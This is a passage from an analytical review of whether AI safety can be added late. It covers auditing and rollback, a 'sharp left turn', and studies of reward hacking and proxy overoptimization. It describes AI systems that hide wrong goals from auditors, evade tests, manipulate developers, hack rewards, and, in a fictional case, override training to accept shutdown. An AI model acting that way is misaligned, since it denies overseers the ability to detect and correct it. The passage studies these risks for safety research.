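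Korzekwa adds that the deadline for adding safety may come before release. Many proposals for regulating AI follow the product safety model, in which a company builds something, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This works only if the harm starts with release. A sufficiently capable system could do damage during development, for instance by manipulating its developers or exploiting weaknesses in the computers it runs on.

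This problem arises only if a system has a wrong goal, plans around its own correction, and hides this from everyone who checks. The best counterargument is that developers can make this very hard to hide.

### Catching failures and correcting them

Sam Bowman defends that reply in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman argues that developers who can't yet guarantee a well-behaved system may still be able to notice when they have built a bad one and try again. He limits the claim to early artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields.

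The developer starts with a pretrained model and post-trains it in the ordinary way. At several points, auditors examine the model using many methods at once. They look for signs of hidden aims in its internal activity, prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant, and try to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind the post-training as far as necessary, and try again with a changed version. Monitoring after release gives them further chances to catch problems. If the process keeps failing in the same way, the developer changes plans.

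Bowman's case has four premises: some known technique can detect dangerous misalignment before it does unrecoverable harm; ordinary training may well go wrong; ordinary training can succeed without a deep breakthrough; and nobody will soon have a theory that reliably predicts which attempts will succeed. As an early example, he cites partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, in which evaluations found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks that the developers then partly fixed. He also wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because misalignment that escapes every test may also go uncounted.

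The value of many checks depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose six checks each miss 30% of bad models. If they fail independently, only 0.07% of bad models get past all six. If a shared weakness defeats all six in 5% of cases, about 5% get through, and a seventh check with the same weakness would hardly help. Bowman therefore wants researchers who know all the checks to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether any can get through.

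He also warns that repeated attempts can select for a model that evades the tests. This depends heavily on the training, as an invented example shows. In it, good models always pass the tests, 1% of bad ones also pass, and each attempt is a fresh start.

| Share of attempts that produce a bad model | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the model that passes is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
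| 99% | 50 | 50% |

Although the tests are equally good in both rows, a developer who passes only after dozens of attempts should be much less confident in the model than one who passes on the second. In practice, the attempts are not independent. Learning from each failure should make bad models rarer, but adjusting the training in response to the same tests may make the bad ones harder to catch. Bowman thinks an excellent and varied set of checks might still work after thousands of rounds, but a handful of rounds could undermine a set of only two or three.

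Bowman's method is a retrofit in one sense, because the correction comes after pretraining. But the developer needs the checks, the saved earlier versions and the willingness to discard work before the warning sign appears. Bowman accepts that each new attempt might mean throwing away much of a costly training run. He also expects his assumptions to start failing for systems substantially better than people at reasoning, and hopes that human-level systems will have done much of the necessary safety research by then. So he disputes the strong form of the retrofit claim for a particular range of capability, but mostly doesn't dispute the weak form.

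### Nobody can recall published weights

A developer can replace a model overnight on its own computers, but once it has published the weights (the model's parameters), it can't replace other people's copies. Those people can also run their copies without the developer's filters and monitoring. By this argument, the developer can't retrofit anything after publication.

This is true of the files themselves, but it matters less for unintended behaviour than for misuse. By definition, users don't want unintended behaviour either, so most have a reason to install a corrected version, as car owners have a reason to respond to a recall. Some won't hear about the correction, and others will keep the old version because their products depend on how it behaves. People who want the harmful behaviour have no reason to update.

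Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the risk of publishing a model should be measured against what people can already do with existing models and other technology, and they call the difference marginal risk. Using a framework they helped to develop, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding flaws in software and substantial for creating intimate images of people without their consent. The first judgement was about the models of early 2024, and every stronger release needs a new one. They also recognise that keeping weights private may have an advantage, since the developer can monitor the model's use and identify abuse afterwards. In 2024 they thought there was too little reliable evidence to say how well this worked.

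### Abilities may extend further than good behaviour

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that a system's abilities will at some point extend to situations far outside its training while its good behaviour does not. He calls this a "sharp left turn". If he is right, a retrofit could pass every test for years and fail just when the system became dangerous.

His explanation for the difference is that many tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic and physical world lie behind all of them. A system that reasons badly gets bad results, and training corrects it. But good reasoning can serve any goal, and nothing comparable pulls the goal towards what the developers wanted. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people came to want food and sex. When they became clever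 enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms to have sex without it, rather than starting to pursue reproduction for its own sake.

In his fictional example, a company called OpenMind tries to make a system accept being shut down by training it to let certain characters remove it from video games. The system also learns to answer moral questions well, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Then the system gets much better at subjects far from its training. It still avoids fooling itself, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but the incentive to stay switched on overrides what it learned about accepting shutdown.

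It is hard to say what evidence would count against this view. Soares doesn't consider good answers to moral questions much evidence either way, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without the turn, though he can't specify those levels beforehand.

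Pope rejects the analogy altogether, arguing that evolution and network training work so differently that an outcome of one is no valid reason to expect it from the other. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave him a $50,000 first prize in 2023 for an essay against the premises of the sharp left turn. He and Belrose also think that human values are easy for a network to learn and to base its decisions on, so systems growing more capable would acquire those values before they acquired the ability to destroy civilisation. Soares gave the same reply as MIRI, that knowing what people want is not the same as pursuing it. Pope answered that this again missed the point, because the claim was about what the system would base its decisions on.

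Belrose and Pope, who put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, argue that each controllable generation of AI can help to control the next, even once systems exceed human ability. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed, provided that each generation can make sure the next one really shares its goals. He pointed out that people might achieve only a weaker kind of control, in which monitoring and restrictions prevent catastrophe while the system's own goals remain bad. With this weaker control, the chain could break at the first generation whose work is too difficult for people to check. Belrose and Pope's case for optimism is weakest here, because people could not tell from a good record with earlier generations which kind of control they had.

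*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people supervise the system. A system that people correct while it learns a new field gets new lessons in good behaviour along with the new abilities, whereas one that learns alone for months may get only the abilities. Soares's argument is therefore much stronger for systems that teach themselves than for those that developers retrain and test at every step.

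### Designing for a system nobody has seen

All six arguments seem to favour an early start, but starting early means designers have to make a system safe before they know what it is like. Car makers crash test cars, see what breaks and improve the design. A safety engineer with no car to crash would have to guess which parts break, and might spend years on the wrong ones. On this view, designers can work on the real problem only once they have a system to test.

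Some of the best support for this view comes from people who worry about late correction. Karnofsky compares research on today's systems with trying to learn human medicine from mice, since today's systems may lack the abilities that matter later. He writes that preparing for systems far beyond human ability is like planning for first contact with extraterrestrials. In *Quick takes*, Soares warns that first scientific theories tend to fail in new conditions, as even Newtonian mechanics did at high energies. His target is trust in theories about today's systems when much stronger ones arrive, but the warning also applies to a safety design drawn up before the system exists, because that design is a first theory too.

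Developers therefore have to choose between acting early, when they have more options, and acting late, when they have more information. Some early work avoids this trade-off. Developers can save earlier versions of a model, keep detailed records of its training and set up independent checks without knowing what will go wrong. A design meant to make the finished system safe by itself depends much more on whether its designers foresaw the right problem.

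### When a safety measure only postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that safety work itself may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

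1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the world is expected to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The second premise is close to the capability claim, so anyone who accepts that claim but rejects the conclusion has to find a mistake elsewhere in the argument or explain how safety measures change the relationship between capability and danger. Cappelen and colleagues do not extend the argument to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous with time.

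A simple hypothetical model illustrates the argument and its limits. In it, a failure in the first year does 1 unit of harm, and the harm doubles with each year the failure is delayed.

| Safety measure | Chance of failure in each year, if none has happened yet | Expected harm of the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1.13 |
| Only postpones failure | 60% | 3.00 |
| Postpones failure and cuts the harm by 70% | 60% | 0.90 |
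| Prevents failure better every year | 60%, then a quarter of the previous year's chance | 0.82 |

In the second row, failure is still certain eventually, and making it less likely each year more than doubles the expected harm, as with the climber's chalk. In the third row, the second premise doesn't hold as the argument uses it, because the later failure does less damage even though the system is more powerful. The damage has to be cut by more than 62.5% to make up for the delay. In the last row, the first premise doesn't hold, because there is about a 32% chance that no failure ever occurs. This works only if the chance of failure falls faster than the harm grows.

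Cappelen and colleagues doubt that prevention can improve so quickly. Every safety measure ultimately depends on fallible people or equipment, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires very fine control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. They compare this with darts, where hitting a bullseye that fills 10% of the board may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board. Even if safety keeps pace on average, a brief lapse could cause a disaster. These difficulties are serious if the possible harm has no limit. If it has a limit, prevention only has to reach a fixed level, and delaying a failure that would already be as bad as possible doesn't make it worse.

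They raise similar doubts about measures to soften the harm, and add that these may also delay failures or spread them out over time, which increases the chance of a very late and very bad one. But they concede that if somebody fixed handles to the rock, the climber would be less likely to fall and could also grab them to slow a fall. They write that climbing with handles "could be a great idea", even though she would get higher.

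Another reply is that the first failure isn't the only one that matters. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, when only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack much larger but reduces the total number of deaths. They say that replies of this kind challenge the third premise, but the example instead contradicts the second, which treats the first failure as a guide to the overall outcome.

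People might also learn from a failure and do better afterwards. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This assumes that one climb doesn't affect the next, but anyone who expects people to learn thinks it does. Their definition of failure also requires 10,000 deaths, so it leaves out the warning signs and small accidents that Bowman's developers would learn from.

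Finally, the third premise concerns how powerful the system is when it fails, not how late it fails. A measure that delays failure by slowing the growth of capability may leave the system no more powerful when it does fail. The premises apply much better to a filter that is added late and hides small faults, which reassures a developer who is building a more powerful system.

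## Late safety measures in other technologies

Engineers in older industries have often had to make existing systems safer, and writers on AI cite their experience as a precedent. The most precise-looking example is Hendrycks and Mazeika's estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

### Where the 75% figure comes from

The estimate comes from *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* (1984), which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the Logistics Management Institute, an adviser to the US Department of Defense. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as drawing on several technologies, though its subject was military aircraft. The figure also varies between citations. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives 70–80% in the text and 80% in a diagram that credits Frola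 and Miller. Neither Hendrycks and Mazeika nor Fleming and Leveson explain what counts as one decision or how anybody counted them.

*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (Jones, 1987), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, drew many of its case histories from the institute's 1984 study. System safety is the practice of looking for hazards in a design before they cause accidents, and Jones wrote that nobody formally logged its successes and failures. The 75% is therefore probably an estimate by people who knew the industry well, not a measurement.

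Even an exact figure for the share of decisions made early would be a poor measure of the harm done by starting late, because some decisions matter more than others and some early ones are easy to reverse. *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, a study of a company developing unmanned aircraft, found that engineers revised more than half of the decisions they had made in the concept phase, but that a defect from that phase took over ten times as much rework if they detected it late.

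Fleming and Leveson explain that once engineers have settled the basic design, they can no longer choose a different arrangement that avoids the hazard. They have to add spare components or make parts much stronger than normal use requires, which raises costs and often reduces performance. This makes safety look inherently expensive, although much of the expense comes from adding it late. But they also found early safety work poor in practice. One early hazard analysis for a new air traffic system listed "Human error" as a possible cause, which gives a designer almost no useful information. Fleming and Leveson were proposing a better method of early analysis, so they had a reason to stress this weakness, but the same lack of information makes it hard to design safety for an AI system nobody has seen.

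The cost figures in Jones suggest that preventing accidents saves money, but they don't compare starting early with starting late. The 1984 study put the annual cost of US military aviation accidents and safety modifications at over $1 billion, along with more than 200 lives. A typical safety programme for a major aircraft cost $5–10 million over ten years, less than the $25 million price of one F-18. In a 1986 request for more funds, the Naval Safety Center claimed savings of at least four to one. One of Jones's cases compares early and late measures more directly. A project manager removed a valve from a helicopter's crash-resistant fuel system to save money. The valve could be retrofitted, but the manager put it back only after an accident showed why it was needed.

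An early start doesn't guarantee lasting safety either. The 1984 study praised the safety effort that NASA had run since the Apollo fire and concluded, "It works." Jones had to add a footnote after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. NASA had come to treat known faults in the rocket boosters as acceptable risks, which contributed to the accident.

### Does a late repair cost more?

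Software engineers have made the more testable claim that the cost of fixing a defect rises steeply the longer it stays in a project. They usually trace this claim to Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and again in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The usual explanation is that later work builds on earlier work. Correcting one sentence in a specification after the program exists may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, the tests and the manual.

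In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. Boehm's chart used data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, but other researchers never had access to the individual data points. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources based on real projects, and the results they collected varied enormously. The table shows some of these results alongside the aircraft study.

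| Evidence | Cost of a late repair compared with an early one |
|---|---|
| Toshiba, large projects | 137 times |
| IBM, large projects | 117 times |
| Unmanned aircraft | More than 10 times |
| NASA's Johnson centre, some non-critical defects | 1.25 times (1.5 hours against 1.2) |
| 171 software projects, 2006–2014 | No consistent or substantial increase |

The last row shows Menzies and colleagues' own test, which compared the effort of resolving issues soon after their introduction with the effort in later phases. In the great majority of their results, delay did not significantly increase the effort. They suggest that the effect of delay may partly reflect older programming tools, since programmers in 1976 worked with punch cards, whereas modern tools let them change existing code quickly.

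The study is limited by its demanding definition of the effect, which requires repair in one phase to take more effort than the sum of the figures for all earlier phases. If a repair took 1 hour in the first phase, 2 in the second and 2.5 in the third, the third figure would not qualify, although it is two and a half times the first. All 171 teams also used the Team Software Process, a method that two authors' employer had developed and promoted. The authors disclose this and argue that the method mostly records what a project does anyway. That may be so, but teams that keep careful records may also keep code that is easy to repair.

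More importantly, the study measured the work of resolving an issue, not the harm done before the repair or the difficulty of getting millions of people to install it. Also, most defects are places where a program departs from its design, whereas a safety retrofit often has to give the system a property that the design never had.

One case that Menzies and colleagues cite may help reconcile the conflicting results. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing, and the effort needed for repairs rose slowly. Boehm credited this to a development process that had dealt with the risky parts of the architecture first. The weak form of the retrofit claim therefore seems to hold where a lot of other work depends on the part that has to change, but it is not a general law of software.

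### Adding signatures to domain names

Hendrycks and Mazeika also point to the early internet, whose designers gave little thought to security. For example, engineers have spent decades trying to add the security that the first version of the domain name system lacked.

The Domain Name System, which Paul Mockapetris designed in 1983, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. A computer sends the name to a server called a resolver, which gets the address from other servers and stores it for a while. The original resolvers had no way to check who had written an answer. If a forged reply looked right and arrived before the real one, the resolver would store it and direct everyone who asked for that name to the attacker's machine. In 1990 Steven Bellovin worked out how an attacker could use weaknesses in the system to break into computers, but he held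 his paper back until 1995 because nobody had a good remedy.

Engineers chose to secure the domain name system by having the owner of each name sign its records cryptographically. A resolver checks the signature with the owner's key, checks that key with the level above, such as .com, and continues up to a single key at the root. Engineers published a first standard in 1997 and a revision in 1999, but the revision would not work at the size the internet had reached. If the operator of .com changed its key, it would have had to issue new signatures for every signed name beneath it. A redesign in 2005 solved this, but anyone could still copy the whole list of names by asking repeatedly, because a server proved that a name did not exist by returning a signed record naming its nearest neighbours in the list. In 2008, engineers published a way to obscure the names in these records. The root was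 signed in July 2010 and .com in March 2011, nearly 28 years after the system's original design.

Adoption has remained slow since then. By about 2024, roughly a third of users relied on resolvers that checked signatures, according to measurements by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Fewer than one .com name in 20 had a signature. A lookup is protected only if the resolver checks signatures and the name has one, so if the two were independent and every name equally popular, the system would protect fewer than 2% of .com lookups.

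A cruder repair spread much faster. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a much more practical way to forge replies, and the makers of resolver software released a joint fix within months. Previously, a forged reply had to match a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. The fix made resolvers send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for its connections, and a forged reply had to match that too. This raised the number of combinations to up to about 4 billion, which made forgery much harder but still possible. The operator of a resolver could install this fix alone and benefit immediately. An owner who signs a name benefits only from resolvers that check signatures, and risks making the site unreachable through them if a signature expires before the owner renews it.

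The mathematics for signatures existed in 1983, but signing and checking every DNS record would have been a heavy burden for computers of the time, so the later problems don't prove that Mockapetris should have included them. Adoption is also low partly because signatures are less needed now that encrypted web connections protect people from many of the same forgeries. Still, the history shows that a late safety measure can be technically sound and fail to reach most of the system, because thousands of independent organisations have to act and few have much reason to go first.

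### Android's new code

Programmers wrote much of the low-level code in Android, Google's operating system for phones, in C and C++, languages that leave them to manage the computer's memory by hand. A mistake can make a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved, or keep using memory it has already given up, and an attacker can sometimes exploit this to take control of the phone. In 2019, 11 years after the first Android phone, these memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's known vulnerabilities.

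Rewriting all the old code would have been very expensive, so Google left most of it alone and began to write more of its new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust for low-level components from 2021. These languages prevent most memory-safety mistakes, either by keeping the faulty program from compiling or by stopping it when it runs. Google reported that the yearly number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and that their share of all vulnerabilities had fallen to 24% by 2024.

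The old code didn't have to change because most of these flaws are in new or recently altered code. Older code has fewer because programmers fix the mistakes that they and outside researchers find over time. If they fixed 30% of the remaining flaws each year and nobody added new ones, 17% would be left after five years. The drop from 223 to 85 is about 27% a year, close to this hypothetical rate, even though Google was still adding some C and C++.

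Google had no control version of Android for comparison, and it was also improving its testing and adding other defences during those years, so the new languages may not account for all of the improvement. They also don't prevent many other errors, such as an app showing one customer's data to another. Still, this late safety measure worked on a very large system, and Google was willing to commit the resources it required. Each new component was safer as soon as it shipped, regardless of the state of the rest of the system, and Google didn't need to persuade thousands of outsiders to take part.

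### When the safety measure is the hazard

A late change can also create a new hazard. Jones describes a modification to the CH-47D, a transport helicopter that carries loads slung beneath it. The original design had a single hook, and engineers designed a three-hook attachment to hold loads more securely. A safety engineer then realised that if one hook jammed when the others opened, the crew would probably be unable to control the aircraft, and the loose cables might hit the rotor blades. The engineers changed the design so that either all the hooks opened or none did.

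Late in the construction of the Enrico Fermi nuclear reactor in Michigan, its builders added zirconium plates below the core solely as a safety measure, to help contain the fuel if it ever melted. In October 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted before anyone caught the problem. The accident injured nobody.

The sociologist Charles Perrow discussed the Fermi accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and argued that technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tight coupling means that problems spread before anybody can intervene. Several small faults can then combine into a disaster, and a safety device may make this more likely because it is one more part that can interact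 with the others. An accident can also happen without any part breaking. Fleming and Leveson give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistakenly registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Perrow's argument applies to early safety devices too, but it applies more strongly to late ones because engineers have to fit them around parts that were designed without them. The argument doesn't justify rejecting every late device. Airliners have become much more automated since the 1980s, and although some of that automation has confused crews, their safety record improved about fivefold over the following three decades. Other researchers have studied organisations that run complex and dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. Engineers have to weigh the risk a device adds against the risk it removes, and they can estimate the added risk only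 if they can work out which parts of the system the device will affect.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have an advantage over most of these engineers because they replace their models within months. An aircraft may fly for decades, and the domain name system is over 40 years old. A developer who finds a better way to train for safety can use it in the next model and retire the old one, much as Google improved Android through its new code. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, one company can make the change for every user, so the internet is a poor precedent. It is a better precedent for models whose weights are public, and perhaps for the protocols that different companies' AI systems use to communicate. If those protocols spread without a way to check who sent a message, adding one later could again require thousands of organisations to act together.

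The comparison with Android has two other weaknesses. Old Android code became safer as people found its flaws, but a model that is replaced after a few months has little time to improve this way, and its successor may behave differently and need new testing. Google also knew which mistakes its new languages would prevent, because their tools checked every program against fixed rules. No training method offers a comparable guarantee about a model's behaviour.

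Trained networks differ most from these other technologies in how people find the side effects of a repair. The engineer who worried about the helicopter's hooks could study the design and reason about what would happen if one jammed. A programmer who changes a specification can usually trace which code depends on it. A trained network has no explicit control structure to study, so a developer who changes its behaviour has to look for side effects mostly by testing. The finding that late software repairs are often cheap came from programs that people could read, so it may not apply to trained networks.

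Operators can restrict how a system is used before its fault has been corrected. Jones reports that a safety engineer examining the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command it to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He alerted the teams for the RF-4C and the A-7D, which he knew used the same system. The military quickly barred all of these aircraft from certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the fault. An AI developer can likewise withdraw a model's access to a tool without knowing what went wrong in the network, provided someone has noticed the failure and users can manage without the tool for a while.

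## Experiments that vary capability

Engineering history bears mostly on the retrofit claim, since nobody built a more powerful helicopter with exactly the same flaw to see whether it would do more harm. AI researchers can come closer to that experiment by keeping a task and its flawed reward the same, changing how capable the system is, and measuring how the outcome people wanted changes.

### Nine flawed rewards

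Two studies from 2022 varied capability most directly. They are dated, because they tested far weaker systems than today's, but their designs are cleaner than those of most later studies.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used reinforcement learning to train small neural networks in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each wrong in a known way, and trained the networks on these rather than on the true reward, which they could also calculate. They varied capability mostly by increasing the number of parameters, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the setting.

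| Setting | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | Did not fall |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Rewarded average speed instead of short commutes | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near a junction | Fell abruptly |
| COVID | Gave too little weight to health | Did not fall |
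| COVID | Left out political cost | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | Did not fall |
| Riverraid | Added a penalty for shooting | Did not fall |
| Insulin | Counted health risk instead of cost | Fell without a sharp drop |

The clearest case is the proxy that rewarded average speed. The network controlled a car that had to join a highway from a side road. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car and never merged. Suppose that 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 45 km/h and the average is 45. If it stays put, the other 19 drive at 50 and the average, counting the stationary car, is 47.5. Staying put therefore gives a higher proxy score, even though the waiting driver never gets to work.

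Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition. The small networks gave little warning of it, which suggests that a large system's behaviour is hard to predict by testing smaller ones. In most cases the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together across a network's runs, so the proxy did not look obviously bad, yet larger networks still did worse on the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted network. On at least one of five tasks, each detector they tried was at best slightly better than chance.

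The results also fit the theory that omissions are especially dangerous. Four of the proxies included the right aims but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these did harm. The other five measured something other than those aims, or measured them in only part of the road network, and four of these did harm. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could reasonably worry more about what a proxy leaves out than about its exact weights.

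In four of the nine cases, larger networks did no harm. In Riverraid, where the proxy rewarded staying alive with as little shooting as possible, larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points in the ordinary game. The result also depends on how capability is measured. The proxy that undervalued smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but training a network on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

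"True reward" also depends on whose interests the researchers chose. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. They count as worse because Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, using an extra 4,200 units to prevent one visit roughly breaks even. Many patients would pay more than that to avoid the emergency, so the insulin result is much weaker evidence of harm than the stopped car.

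These networks were tiny (one of the trusted ones had a single layer of four units), and each learned only one task, without any understanding of what a commute is for. So the study can show that a better optimiser may do more harm when the flaw stays the same, but it cannot test the objection that a general-purpose system would understand what people meant.

### How hard developers can push a scorer

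Language models allow a closer test, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran one on models from the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of those comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Finally, they optimized a language model to score well on a proxy and checked the results against the gold model.

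They pushed in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model itself. For both methods, let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gain in gold score was close to

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

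Here *α* describes how much gold score the model gains per unit of distance before the proxy's errors start to erode it, and *β* describes how quickly they do so. The two methods have different values of *α* and *β*. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and disappears at twice that distance. The logarithm in the second makes the decline more gradual. (That formula fails very near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

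With invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, best-of-*n* works out as follows.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with different kinds of error. If the proxy is the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, choosing the highest scores partly means choosing answers whose noise happened to be high. The gold score then rises less than the proxy score, which is reflected in *α*, but more optimisation never lowers it. The decline comes mostly from *β*, which reflects errors that appear when the model starts producing answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length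 well after it stops helping. They tested the best-of-*n* formula by fitting it to data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Either the proxy or the language model can be made more capable in this experiment. A larger proxy had a smaller *β*, so the language model could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Making the proxy more capable therefore reduces the flaw. The capability claim, however, is about improving the language model while the proxy stays the same. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

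This result doesn't support the claim. The theory assumes that a more capable system optimises a proxy further, and here the larger model did not. But two sizes are a very small sample, and both models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for models that can. The formulas also leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

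*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A crude flaw in the training data can therefore affect a weaker model more than a stronger one.

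Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the largest dataset held 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimisation achieves nothing useful and may do damage. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to a million, say. Aouad and colleagues kept the answering model fixed, so they did not test the capability claim directly. But if stronger systems do optimise harder, developers will have trouble keeping up just by collecting more human judgements.

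Retraining the proxy on fresh judgements may help more. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this at regular intervals, with the model covering the same total distance in *k* equal stages. Under simplifying assumptions, this adds *βd* log *k* to the gain. With reinforcement learning, an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.5, a model that goes a distance of 7.4 with one fixed proxy ends up with no gain, whereas with four stages it gains about 5.1. Gao and colleagues derived this result without running the experiment, and they expected it not to hold if the stages became too short. It agrees with the earlier theoretical result that timely revision can compensate for a proxy's flaws.

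### Consistent and erratic failures

A system that pursues the wrong aim should make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures become more or less like this as models improve. They gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every mistake is the same, and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

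On a coding task with one test, where passing counts as 1 and failing as 0, a model that always fails has a bias of 1 and no variance. Its incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, is therefore 0. A model that passes 80% of the time has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%. If it improves to 95%, its total error drops from 0.20 to 0.05, but its incoherence rises to 95%. Incoherence can therefore rise without a model becoming more erratic overall, if its consistent mistakes disappear faster than its variable ones.

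The strongest finding was that models made more erratic errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, and for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result. When Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, they found more incoherence in the longer ones, even though these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

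The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on general knowledge questions, grouped by how long the largest model spent reasoning about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

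If this pattern continues, capable systems may fail through erratic mistakes more than through scheming, which would affect which safety measures work. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 20% of attempts, independently each time. If a developer asks it three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 10%. If the model is wrong about the same 20% of questions every time, asking again doesn't help. Majority voting also can't correct an action the model has already taken, such as deleting a folder. Hägele and colleagues likewise note that actions in the world often can't be undone.

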